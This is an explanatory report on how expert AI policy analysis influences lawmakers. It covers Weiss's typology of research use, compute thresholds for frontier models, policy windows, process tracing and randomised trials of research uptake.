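# How expert analysis of AI policy reaches lawmakers

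## What does it mean for a government to use an analysis?

AI policy analysis is writing about what AI systems can do, what harm or benefit may follow, and what governments should do about it. Much of it comes from universities and from think tanks, which are research organisations that exist to inform public policy. AI companies also publish proposals, including some for rules that would bind them. Governments request analysis too, often by convening a panel of experts. These authors hope to reach legislators, the committee staff who advise them on bills, the agencies that write and enforce detailed rules, and heads of government such as presidents and governors.

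Some of this writing is very technical. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log what they use all their chips for, so that auditors could verify a slowdown in research. Other writing is closer to a draft law. California's governor vetoed one AI bill and then convened an expert working group. A 2025 California Assembly committee analysis describes the next bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. The committee staff who wrote that analysis acted as intermediaries, people or bodies that select and translate research for officials. A legislator may read only an intermediary's summary of an expert report, a few sentences long.

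A government can "use" an analysis in several different ways. A legislator who rewrites a clause after reading a report has used it, and so has a minister who quotes the report to defend a law that was going to pass anyway. A tally of how often governments act in line with expert advice would count both without distinguishing them. Scholars of public policy have studied the difference since the 1970s, mostly with social science in mind, and their terms apply to AI with little adjustment.

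### Frontier models and compute thresholds

In AI law, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes the term as marking a position rather than a technology. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, because better ones appear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies the term to a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

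That definition is hard to put in a statute because somebody has to run the comparison repeatedly. Legislators have mostly used training compute instead, which is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at a chosen number of these operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations.

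California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. New York chose the same figure. The European Union's AI Act does not use the word "frontier", but it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, has high-impact capabilities and so falls under its rules on systemic risk.

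According to Rijo, compute appeals to legislators because it is easy to count and hard to fake. But it is only a stand-in for capability. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the statement and added that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 instead directed federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for designating "covered frontier models", according to the newsletter AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). The term "frontier model" may therefore cover different systems in a research paper than in a statute.

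### Weiss's seven models

In the United States, federal money for social science had by the 1970s raised an awkward question, namely whether anyone in government was using the results. The sociologist Carol Weiss took it up in a 1979 article, "The Many Meanings of Research Utilization", and answered that people who argued about "use" were often talking about different things. A website of paper summaries sets out the seven meanings she distinguished, in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*:

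- The knowledge-driven model: basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to application. Weiss thought this rare in social science, whose findings seldom compel anyone and do not readily turn into a technology.
- The problem-solving model: officials and researchers agree on a goal, and research helps to find the means. Officials either draw on existing work or commission new studies.
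- The interactive model: researchers are one group among many, along with journalists, planners, politicians, interest groups and aides, all trying to make sense of a problem together.
- The political model: decision makers have already taken sides, for reasons of interest or ideology, and research becomes ammunition for whichever side it suits.
- The tactical model: the findings hardly matter. An agency points to research in order to deflect criticism, or allies itself with well-known researchers for the prestige.
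- The enlightenment model: concepts and general perspectives, the product of many studies, percolate through the informed public and alter how people think about an issue.
- Research as part of the intellectual enterprise of society: research and policy both follow the fashions of their period, and each influences the other. Fashion also affects what funders will pay for, and so what researchers can study at all.

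Most people who commission a report probably have the problem-solving model in mind. Weiss called its expectations "wildly optimistic" and listed what would have to coincide for a study to settle a decision. There must be a well-defined decision and officials with the responsibility and jurisdiction to make it. The outcome must depend at least partly on information, and somebody must have identified which information is missing. Research must supply that information in terms that match the circumstances of the choice. The findings must be clear, unambiguous, well supported and powerful, and must not run counter to strong political interests. The officials must receive them while they are considering the issue, and must understand them.

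That makes roughly nine conditions, and if any one fails, the analysis won't directly affect the decision. As an illustration, if each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all nine would hold together about 13% of the time. Most of them are outside the researcher's control. An author can write clearly and gather strong evidence, but cannot create a pending decision or remove a hostile interest group. Weiss acknowledged that studies occasionally affect decisions directly, but these were usually narrow, low-level decisions, and most studies seemed to her to have no visible effect.

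### Knowledge creep

Officials read research even though it rarely settles their decisions. In a 1977 article, Weiss suggested that they use it mainly to orient themselves to problems and only secondarily to find solutions. Conaway, a former chief research officer of a state education department, quotes the article with some regret at not having read it sooner.

*Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) reports on interviews with 155 people in high-level positions at federal, state and local mental health agencies. Weiss and two colleagues asked them whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions on the job. Eleven percent said never. Another 22% balked at the word "consciously" but thought research entered their work somehow. Ten percent said yes but could not describe how. Half described general purposes, such as keeping up with the field or setting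 a direction, and only 7% could describe a fairly concrete application. One official explained that what you read becomes part of your experience. Weiss called this slow absorption "knowledge creep".

The other half of Weiss's argument concerns decisions, which many of these senior people did not believe they made. Federal officials said that Congress decided and they wrote the guidelines, state officials described themselves as a conduit for money, and local directors felt constrained by everybody else's rules. Policy often took shape through what Weiss called accretion. In one of her illustrations, a local programme phones a federal agency to ask what to do when it has more applicants than places, and a staff member gives off-the-cuff advice. Over the next few weeks, programmes in three more cities call and get the same advice. It has become policy without any meeting to which a researcher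 could have sent a study, so research could influence it only through what the staff member already knew.

The interviews record what officials said about themselves, and officials have some reason to appear well read. Weiss and her colleagues at first doubted the positive answers, but came to trust them because the detailed descriptions were so plausible. Still, an official could sincerely believe that research mattered even if the outcome would have been the same without it. These officials were also specialists who had followed the literature of their own field for years, whereas a legislator facing a first AI bill may have absorbed very little. A particular report probably has more room to influence such a legislator, since entering a new field was one of the main occasions when Weiss's officials looked for research. Another was when they expected a challenge and wanted something authoritative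 to cite.

Weiss also did not think that creep was necessarily good. Ideas that spread this way lose their qualifications, and some were wrong to begin with. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes her warning that the process may resemble "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment.

### From seven models to three uses

Later scholars found seven categories too many to work with. According to the study protocol *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, Donald Pelz and Janice Beyer were among those who developed the three-category list that is now standard. Plain names for the three categories are easier to keep apart than the academic ones.

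Direct use, which the literature calls "instrumental", occurs when an analysis changes a specific decision or legal text. Legitimating use, which academics usually call "political", "symbolic" or "tactical", occurs when officials commission or cite an analysis to justify, defend or delay a decision they have already made for other reasons. Conceptual influence, which Weiss called "enlightenment", occurs when research changes how officials understand a problem and which options they consider, without a traceable link to any one decision.

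These categories fit the original seven models only loosely. The knowledge-driven and problem-solving models fall under direct use, and the political and tactical models fall under legitimating use. The interactive model has no obvious place, though much AI policy seems to come from the kind of many-sided conversation it describes.

This report also defines direct use more strictly than much of the literature does. An analysis is used directly only if officials would have decided differently without it. Many definitions require only that an official applied research to a decision, even if the official would have made the same decision anyway. Weiss noted that the stricter requirement makes cases of use even rarer. Survey figures for "instrumental" use are therefore best read as an upper limit on direct use, at least for uses that officials remember.

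Some writers add a fourth category, "imposed" use, for cases where a rule requires officials to consult research. Under SB 53, for example, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence every year from January 2027 and recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. But such a rule explains only why officials consult the research. They could still use it in any of the ways covered by the other three categories.

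The National Research Council doubts that anyone can apply such typologies cleanly, because the categories overlap, outsiders cannot know what an official is thinking, and officials themselves probably could not classify their own uses precisely. *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (Amara, Ouimet and Landry, 2004), a survey of 833 government officials, found that all three uses played a significant role at the same time. Using analysis to legitimate a position need not be cynical. Once officials argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence. The political scientist Christina Boswell treats the symbolic value of knowledge as a resource that politicians want for its own sake.

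### Policy windows

A political crisis can bring about several of Weiss's conditions together, though they would seem very unlikely to coincide if each arose independently. The crisis defines a decision, puts particular people in charge of it, and makes them want information quickly. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such moments in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.

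Kingdon described three mostly independent streams in a political system. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a report for the Brookings Institution, describes them as the recognition of problems, the development of proposals, and politics, meaning elections, lobbying and public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, an available proposal and political willingness coincide, making a decision possible. Kingdon called people who invest time and resources in promoting a change policy entrepreneurs. They try to join the streams while the window lasts. Lobbyists do this in public view, while academics and analysts are "hidden" entrepreneurs.

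A policy proposal usually has to exist before a window opens, because attention moves on before anybody can design a solution from nothing. A report may sit unread for three years and then matter a great deal in a single week, so anyone who judged its influence after twelve months would have called it a failure. Not every shock opens a window. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland which found that the effect of a crisis depends on conditions already in place, such as whether organised groups are ready to mobilise over the issue. Later scholars also distinguish the window in which an issue gets onto the agenda from the one in which a government adopts a policy, because many issues that get onto the agenda never reach the second window.

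Researchers can nearly always find a window in hindsight for a successful reform, which is a weakness of the theory. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, works within Kingdon's framework but acknowledges the complaint that researchers have often failed to define and measure the framework's terms consistently. An open window also makes it harder to tell whether a particular report made a difference. Politicians who badly want to act may take whatever proposal is at hand, so if one report had not existed, another might have served.

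### One report, three uses

An invented case shows how the three uses can fit together. Suppose a university centre publishes a report proposing to require developers of frontier models to tell a state agency about serious incidents within ten days. (California's actual law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.) Hardly anyone reads the report. A year later, an AI system corrupts the records of a large hospital, and within days the governor promises a law on incident reporting.

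The first draft of the bill gives developers a deadline of 30 days. A committee analyst searching for precedents finds the report, which shows that companies often delete the relevant logs after two weeks, and the committee shortens the deadline to ten days. This is direct use, because the deadline would have stayed at 30 days without the report.

At the signing ceremony, the governor holds up the same report and says the law is based on the best available science. This is legitimating use, because the governor had promised the law before anyone in the office knew the report existed. An opponent who had quoted the report's call for further research to argue for waiting until the next session would also have been making legitimating use of it.

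Three years later, officials in the transport department are writing rules for driverless buses, and they begin by asking what should count as an incident and who must hear about it. None of them has read the report. They picked up the question from colleagues, press coverage of the hospital case and the law. This may be conceptual influence, but aviation had incident reporting long before, and the officials could just as easily have got the idea from there.

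Whether the report influenced the government can be answered only for a particular decision. It had no effect on whether the law would exist, since the governor had already promised one. It changed the deadline, but whether it affected the bus rules is unknown. Some answers are much easier to check than others. Two drafts of the bill with different deadlines, and the analyst's memo dated between them, would be good evidence of direct use, while the transport department has no such records to examine.

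## How can anyone tell which kind of influence occurred?

In the invented hospital case, two drafts and a memo showed that a report had shortened a deadline. People who study real laws usually start with only a report that recommends something and a law that does it. They want to know whether the law would have been different without the report.

### Why agreement proves little

A report and a law can match without either influencing the other. An accident may alarm researchers and legislators at the same time, and both may then borrow aviation's existing reporting rules. California and New York chose the same compute threshold, but one cannot tell from this whether one state copied the other or both copied something else.

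A report can also match a law because its sponsor chose people who already favored the policy to write it. A minister who wants to license AI developers can appoint a panel of people who have argued for licensing for years. If the panel recommends licensing and parliament enacts it, every recommendation appears in the law, even though the minister had decided before the panel first met. Some reports also recommend a clause that is already in a draft bill, since bills circulate for months and researchers read them.

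Even if a report had some effect, the size of that effect is hard to establish. *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used* (Davies and Nutley, 2008) distinguishes attribution (whether the research was the key driver of a change) from additionality (how its contribution compares with that of the other drivers). A medical researcher would assess both with a control group, but a legislative session can't be rerun without the report. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018), a review of 144 studies of health research and policy, notes that policy decisions have no such control.

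A few decisions don't have this problem. For example, a fixed formula allocates seats in Congress from the American census count, so a different count could clearly have changed the result. The National Research Council considers such cases uncommon.

### What each use predicts

The three uses should nevertheless leave different traces.

| | Direct use | Legitimating use | Conceptual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
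| Timing | The text changes after officials receive the findings | Officials commit themselves first and cite the report later | Officials adopt the ideas over years, with no clear starting date |
| Wording | Specific details carry over, such as a number or an unusual definition | The report appears in speeches and preambles, while the operative clauses stay as they were | General vocabulary spreads, usually without a citation |
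| Recommendations | Officials adopt some that they had not planned | Officials adopt those that fit the existing plan and drop the rest | Officials discuss new options, which may match no particular list |
| Unwelcome findings | Officials change course | Officials shelve the report, delay it or commission another | Old assumptions slowly become harder to defend |

The last row is probably the most informative. When a report supports what the government already wanted, direct and legitimating use look much alike. They can be told apart when the licensing minister's panel unexpectedly advises against licensing. If the minister then drops the scheme, the report very likely mattered, but if the minister releases the report quietly and continues with the scheme, it didn't influence that decision. Sponsors who choose their panels carefully seldom receive unwelcome findings, so this test is often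 unavailable.

Selective adoption is weaker evidence than it looks. Officials who adopt four of ten recommendations may have wanted those four all along, or they may have read all ten with an open mind and found that the other six cost too much or fell outside their powers. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the officials planned beforehand and why they rejected each of the other six.

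### Process tracing

Checking one case for traces of this kind is called process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, insists that it begins with a good description of the situation at a series of particular moments. One of Collier's examples is Nina Tannenwald's work on why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in crises after 1945. Tannenwald attributed this to a taboo that grew out of horror at their use that year, but first had to establish that the horror had occurred, how widespread it was, and whether it amounted to a taboo. For an AI bill, the equivalent work is to date every draft and find out who had seen the report by each date.

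Collier then sorts evidence into four tests, which differ in what passing or failing would prove. The names of the tests come from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to survive. If a report changed a clause, somebody who worked on the clause must have learned of its findings before the clause changed. If nobody did, direct use is ruled out, but passing the test proves little because staff receive many reports that they never act on.

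A smoking-gun test works the other way round. The name refers to a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun. In the hospital case, the analyst's memo would be this kind of evidence if it gave the report as the reason for the new deadline. Such a memo would strongly support direct use, but its absence would count only slightly against direct use, since analysts often give advice by telephone.

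The weakest test, called a straw in the wind, shifts confidence only slightly whether it passes or fails. For example, finding the word "transparency" in both a bill and a report would only slightly raise confidence that the report influenced the bill. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but evaluators rarely have such evidence, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods.

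Collier treats these categories as a rough guide, because the same fact can serve as a different test depending on what the investigator already knows. If a clause reached its final form a week before a report came out, the report appears to fail a hoop test for influence, unless its authors had briefed the committee a month earlier. In a 2019 addendum, Collier also adopts Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations need not exclude each other. Even if a company lobbied for a clause, the report may still have had an effect, since the lobbyists may have brought it to their meetings.

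### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. The figures below are illustrative.

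Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a report changed one clause of an AI law, and starts with a 25% probability that it did, or odds of 1 to 3. The investigator then finds a distinctive phrase in both the clause and the report. Direct use of the report makes such a match three times as likely, so the odds rise to 3 to 3, a probability of 50%.

Next, the investigator finds a draft of the clause dated two months before the report. Such an early draft is five times more likely if there was no direct use, so the investigator divides the odds of direct use by five. They fall to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. The investigator is now less confident in direct use than at the start, despite the matching phrase.

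The probability stays above zero because the authors may have shown the staff an unpublished version. But 17% may be too high, because the calculation assumes the two clues are independent given either hypothesis, and they may not be. If the early draft already contained the shared phrase, the published report cannot have supplied it, and the match loses most of its value as evidence. Leaving out the factor of three gives odds of 1 to 15, or about 6%.

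The same arithmetic shows why one result of a hoop or smoking-gun test is much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose that staff would have known of the findings in 98% of cases of direct use and in 50% of other cases. Starting again from 25%, passing this hoop test raises the probability of direct use to about 40%, while failing it lowers it to about 1%. Now suppose that a memo crediting the report would survive in 30% of cases of direct use and 1% of others. Finding the memo raises the probability from 25% to about 91%, while not finding it lowers it only to about 19%.

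One objection is that the probabilities are made up. An investigator who began at 50% instead of 25% would have finished the main example at about 38%, and there is no agreed method for choosing the starting point. A fairly low one seems reasonable, since the political scientist William Gormley, quoted by the National Research Council, holds that officials who use science are more likely to be reinforcing an opinion they already have than forming a new one. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, treat all such probabilities as rational degrees of belief, given limited information. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, repeats the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's defence that anyone who infers causes from a case study makes these judgments anyway, and Bayesian analysis makes them visible. Two investigators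 who disagree can then at least see whether they disagree about the phrase or about the draft.

### Counting policy citations

Process tracing is slow and covers one decision at a time. To compare hundreds of reports, researchers usually count citations in policy documents instead. The largest source of these citations is Overton, a searchable index launched in 2019. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the 17.5 million documents in Overton as of June 2025 and found that only 7.7% contained a reference that Overton could match to a scholarly work.

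The share was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations such as the World Health Organization, and 4.7% for governments, which published 85.7% of the documents. Because Overton counts think-tank papers as policy documents, a "policy citation" may mean only that one researcher has cited another. Such a citation is evidence that the work reached an intermediary, but not that it went any further.

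Some references are missing from the data because the software did not detect them. Overton finds scholarly references by matching text against Crossref, a registry of publications. The method works best on Western reference styles, and English-language documents supply 83.3% of the scholarly references in the data. Overton aims to catch at least 80% of scholarly references but generally cannot match papers outside Crossref, according to its help page *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* This is a particular problem for AI, where much influential work first appears as a preprint or a web page. Still, if Overton overlooked one in five of the government documents that cited scholarship, the true share of government documents citing it would be only about 6%. Most government documents seem to cite no research. Murat and colleagues also found that documents on politics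 and law cited less research than those on health or the economy, and AI legislation probably has more in common with the first group.

However, officials can use research without citing it. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, collected 86 documents on childhood obesity from the government of New South Wales and read them closely. Only 21 were publicly available and also cited peer-reviewed research on obesity, so an automated search for such citations would have found none in the other 65. One tender document described promising results from randomised trials in the state without naming the trials. Other documents cited a review commissioned by the health ministry rather than the individual studies that had persuaded the reviewers.

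The same collection included citations that probably had no effect. A plan for a children's weight programme cited a 1988 study for the claim that parental involvement matters, and the researchers could not tell whether the study had influenced the programme or was cited only for appearance. Some papers on the harms of obesity appeared in many of the documents, perhaps because authors had copied references from earlier ones.

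*From Evidence to Impact* (2026) found both problems on a larger scale in diabetes treatment guidelines. It used language-processing software to look for "hidden citations", where the text credits research without a formal reference, and "token citations", where a formal reference is never discussed in the text. Both were pervasive. Hidden citations tended to go to research with more effect on patients and caregivers, and token citations to research with more scientific impact. A count of formal references would therefore have favoured the less useful work. Medical guidelines are also close to a best case, because the people who write them are supposed to appraise the evidence systematically. Few committees drafting AI bills have any such procedure.

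Citation counts are best at detecting legitimating use, because an official who wants to borrow a report's authority has to mention it in public. The counts don't separate legitimating use from direct use, so anyone who treats every citation as evidence of a changed decision will overcount direct use. The counts also miss direct use that happens in an uncited memo, and nearly all conceptual influence.

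### Asking officials and authors

Surveys can reveal uses of expert analysis that never appear in a document, such as a conversation or a paper that changed an official's mind. But people forget, and staff leave. In New South Wales, some of the officials whom Newson and colleagues consulted had trouble recalling which policy documents their own government had produced over the fifteen years, a much easier question than what had influenced them.

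Officials also have reasons not to answer candidly. Few will volunteer that they commissioned a study to delay a decision, so surveys probably undercount legitimating use. They probably overcount direct use, because officials can apply a finding without being swayed by it. Surveys could overcount conceptual influence because officials like to appear well read, or undercount it because, as Davies and Nutley point out, people can use research without being aware of it.

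Researchers and their employers have a stronger interest in the answer. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, surveyed 1,129 Canadian social scientists about a ladder of six stages. It began with researchers sending their results to practitioners, rose through practitioners reading the work, citing it and trying to adopt it, and ended with the results influencing decisions and leading to applications. The researchers reported on all six stages themselves, although they could hardly know whether a report they had sent had changed a stranger's decision. Davies and Nutley add that ladders of this kind suggest an orderly climb towards direct use and neglect conceptual effects.

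Such claims vary a great deal. *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*, a systematic review, reports that 73% of respondents in one survey claimed their study had affected policy, compared with 13% in a survey of people with grants from the charity Asthma UK. The review attributes much of the higher figure to projects for NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. The gap may therefore be mostly real, since NICE was waiting for those results to make a decision. But without outside evidence, nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects differences in how readily people claim credit.

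An investigator can check a claim of influence by interviewing officials or searching their documents. But an organisation that writes up its own successes has usually chosen the cases and the witnesses. In 26 of the 68 assessments of research impact in *Looking both ways*, investigators questioned only researchers, and in five they questioned only decision makers. Most of the 68 traced effects forward from a piece of research. According to Newson and colleagues, this can overstate the role of research, because the investigator never examines what else influenced the decision. It also favours direct use, which is the easiest kind to prove. Working backwards from the decision gives a more realistic picture, but the investigator often can't tell which study mattered. An AI think tank that wanted a credible account of its influence could ask an outsider to trace a sample of decisions backwards,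 including some that went against it.

### Randomised trials

Of these methods, only a trial directly provides a comparison group that did not receive the research. Suppose researchers send a briefing on AI procurement to 100 randomly chosen city governments and nothing to another 100. If 30 cities in the first group and 20 in the second adopt the recommended rule, the best estimate is that the briefing changed ten decisions. The common causes discussed earlier should affect both groups about equally, so they cannot explain the difference, although chance still might with numbers this small.

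The trial would not reveal which ten cities changed course. It would also measure the effect of a deliberately delivered briefing, which is likely to be larger than that of a report on a website. A trial only works for decisions that many similar officials make separately, so it could not measure how a paper affected a single law such as the European Union AI Act. Davies and Nutley also caution that results depend heavily on local conditions, so even a successful trial may be a poor guide to other places.

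Trials are therefore good at measuring direct use, but mostly modest, immediate uses. A well-designed trial could also detect legitimating use by randomly varying whether officials receive findings that support their existing position and recording which findings they cite. Conceptual influence is harder to measure because ideas spread. If officials who received the research talk to officials who didn't, both groups change, and the measured effect shrinks towards zero as the research influences more people.

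### Why conceptual influence is hardest to measure

Conceptual influence usually leaves no dated drafts to compare, as with the bus rules in the hospital example, so there is little evidence for process tracing. Davies and Nutley observe that research may leave few traces once it merges with experience, anecdote and received wisdom. It is also unusually hard to establish what would have happened without a particular paper, since an idea such as "powerful models need outside testing" could have come from dozens of papers.

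Direct observation can help. Davies and Nutley describe a study by John Gabbay and Andrée le May, who watched doctors and nurses in two English general practices to see how they used evidence. The staff relied on what Gabbay and le May called "mindlines", shared and largely unspoken guidelines that grew out of brief reading, experience, and talk with colleagues, patients and drug company representatives. The researchers never saw a clinician follow the textbook sequence of asking a question, searching the literature, appraising the results and applying them. A survey or a citation count would probably have missed the mindlines. But even the observers could not have said what the mindlines would have been if a particular paper had never appeared.

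## How often does research change government decisions in general?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of government decisions that research changes. Researchers have measured narrower things, nearly all outside AI, such as what a town does after its mayor hears about a study, or whether a city keeps using a letter that worked in its own trial. Their results suggest that a good finding sometimes changes a small, cheap decision, but they provide much less evidence about large or contested ones.

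The National Research Council cites an estimate that "evidence-based programs" received about $1.2 billion of the $670 billion in US non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011, or less than 0.2%. This is a crude measure of research's influence and understates it, because it covers only a pilot scheme that formally tied money to proof of effectiveness. Research may also have affected plenty of the remaining spending.

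### What officials and researchers report

Surveys find more use than that, but they don't yield a rate either. The 833 Canadian officials surveyed by Amara and colleagues reported direct, conceptual and legitimating use of university research, but their use varied greatly by policy field. A figure from health or education would therefore be a poor guide to AI, even if officials remembered perfectly. The factors associated with more direct use also differed from those associated with more conceptual or legitimating use, so the factors that get a report quoted may not get it acted on.

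In the US Congress, legitimating use seems to be the most common. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, studied legislative staff and the science and engineering fellows who work alongside them for a year. These offices mostly used scientific information to support positions they already held, and less often to formulate new policies.

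Landry and colleagues examined the stages between Canadian social scientists' research and its use, and found that the main barrier was the first step, sending results to practitioners. Low rates of use may therefore be partly due to research never reaching officials. An experimenter can test this by delivering research to officials and seeing whether they use it.

### When a mayor hears about a study

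Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment in Brazil. At a 2016 convention for mayors about to start their terms, they invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue, and did not invite another 937. An instructor showed attendees a template for a letter reminding residents to pay their taxes, and described randomised trials in which such letters had increased payment. Attendees took home a short printed brief.

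Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know each town's group phoned the mayors and their tax officials. In the control group, 32% of respondents said that their town sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Tax officials, who had little reason to please the researchers, gave much the same answers as mayors.

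Only 38% of the invited mayors came. Averaged over everyone invited, the talk raised adoption of the policy by about four percentage points, or one extra town for every 25 or so invitations. That is a good result for a short talk, but it also means that about nine in ten of the mayors who attended ended up with the same policy they would have had anyway, often because their towns already sent reminders.

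The evidence may not have been what persuaded the others. Some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters exist, though a third of the control group already used them. Hjort and colleagues found that attendance made beliefs about the letters' effect more accurate, even among tax officials who had not attended themselves. However, no group of mayors heard a recommendation without the studies, and the researchers acknowledge that a recommendation alone might have worked just as well.

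In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, and then saw the result of one study. On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their guess to the study's result. About a quarter did not change their guess at all. Officials were no more receptive to results that confirmed their views than to results that contradicted them. They gave more weight to larger studies, but far less than statistical standards would justify. A study in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but officials gave it less than twice the weight.

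### Why cities drop what works

The Brazilian mayors heard about other governments' trials. A city that has run its own trial should be easier to convince, since the evidence is local and its staff helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 such trials in 30 US cities. The cities had worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which designs "nudges", small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence behaviour. One trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version, but most tested a message that the city had not sent before. The nudges raised the targeted outcome by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15%.

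Cities later adopted the tested version in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. The trial results made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 25% of the nudges that had no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a significant positive effect.

The 27% is therefore misleading as a measure of direct use, strictly defined. If a city would have adopted the new letter even after a disappointing trial, the finding did not change its decision. A better estimate of the findings' effect is the gap between 25% and 30%, or about five points. This estimate is rough, because with so few trials a true gap of 20 points would be hard to rule out. The projects may have mattered more than their findings, since many of the new letters would probably not have existed without the projects.

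By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending some version of the letter before the trial. Cities adopted the nudge in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but in only 6 of the 52 where the letter was new. Two of the new communications that cities abandoned had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and nudge specialists, to predict the gap in adoption rates between existing and new letters. The average guess was 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55.

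DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. In their account, a city that already mails a tax notice every year can change the wording with little extra work. After a trial of a new letter, somebody has to find the staff and time to send it again, and usually nobody does. Printing costs don't explain the gap, because it was nearly identical for online messages. Among existing letters, where only the wording could change, the adoption rate was 45% after a statistically insignificant result and 90% after a significant one. That comparison rests on only 21 trials, but it suggests that evidence can matter a great deal once a routine is in place.

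The Brazilian data may show the same pattern. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed them, it appeared much easier to persuade towns that already sent a letter to improve it than to persuade other towns to start sending one, although a different model also fitted the data well.

These findings don't fit well with a popular explanation of why governments neglect research. Scholars often describe researchers and officials as "two communities" kept apart by different languages, values and rewards, an idea that the National Research Council links to a 1979 article by Nathan Caplan. On this view, closer contact should help. But the city staff had designed the trials together with researchers, and in 14 of the 15 cases where a staff member claimed to remember the result years later, they were right. When the researchers asked city officials what would help them adopt successful nudges, the officials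 ranked priority from decision makers highest and stronger evidence near the bottom.

### Contact with Congress

Contact with researchers may matter more in a legislature, where members and their staff deal with many subjects and rarely help to produce the research. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested this in the US Congress by randomly assigning 96 offices either to the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or to a control group that received publicly available research material. Programme staff asked each office in the first group what it needed to know about child and family policy, assembled researchers with the right expertise, and arranged meetings.

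Afterwards, offices in the programme rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than control offices did. The two groups did not differ in how much they valued research for making specific decisions or for defending positions. The first result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of three tested. If the programme had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the three would still reach significance about 14% of the time.

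More concretely, Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3% more of the programme's offices than of control offices introduced a child and family bill containing language about research. About 65% of all the offices introduced such a bill. If the 23.3% means percentage points, and the groups were about the same size, then roughly 77% of the programme's offices and 54% of control offices did so.

This is the only one of these trials to involve a national legislature, so its setting is the most relevant to AI law, but its outcome is a loose measure of influence. Coders counted any reference to research, including a call for new studies, and a sponsor can add either to a bill without changing what the bill requires of anyone. The trial therefore shows that contact probably changed how offices wrote bills, but not whether it changed the policies they chose. Most bills that members introduce also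 never become law.

Crowley and Scott reported in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) that federal behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to be enacted as those that did not. The evidence may have helped these bills pass. But sponsors who have experienced staff and seriously intend to pass a bill probably also cite more research, which could produce the same correlation.

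### How AI regulation compares

The measures in the Brazilian and city trials cost little and had no organised opponents. Randomised trials had measured their effects, and a mayor or department could adopt them without asking a legislature. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously political, and acknowledge that this choice made a change of policy more likely. Most of Weiss's conditions for direct use therefore already held in these trials, whereas a law on frontier models meets fewer of them.

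| Weiss's condition | Tax letters and city nudges | A frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| A defined decision is pending | Mostly met, since officials can act at any time | Met while a bill is moving, otherwise not |
| The officials have authority to decide | Met | Partly met, since two chambers and a governor or president usually have to agree |
| The outcome depends on information | Largely met | Met for details such as deadlines, less so for whether to regulate at all |
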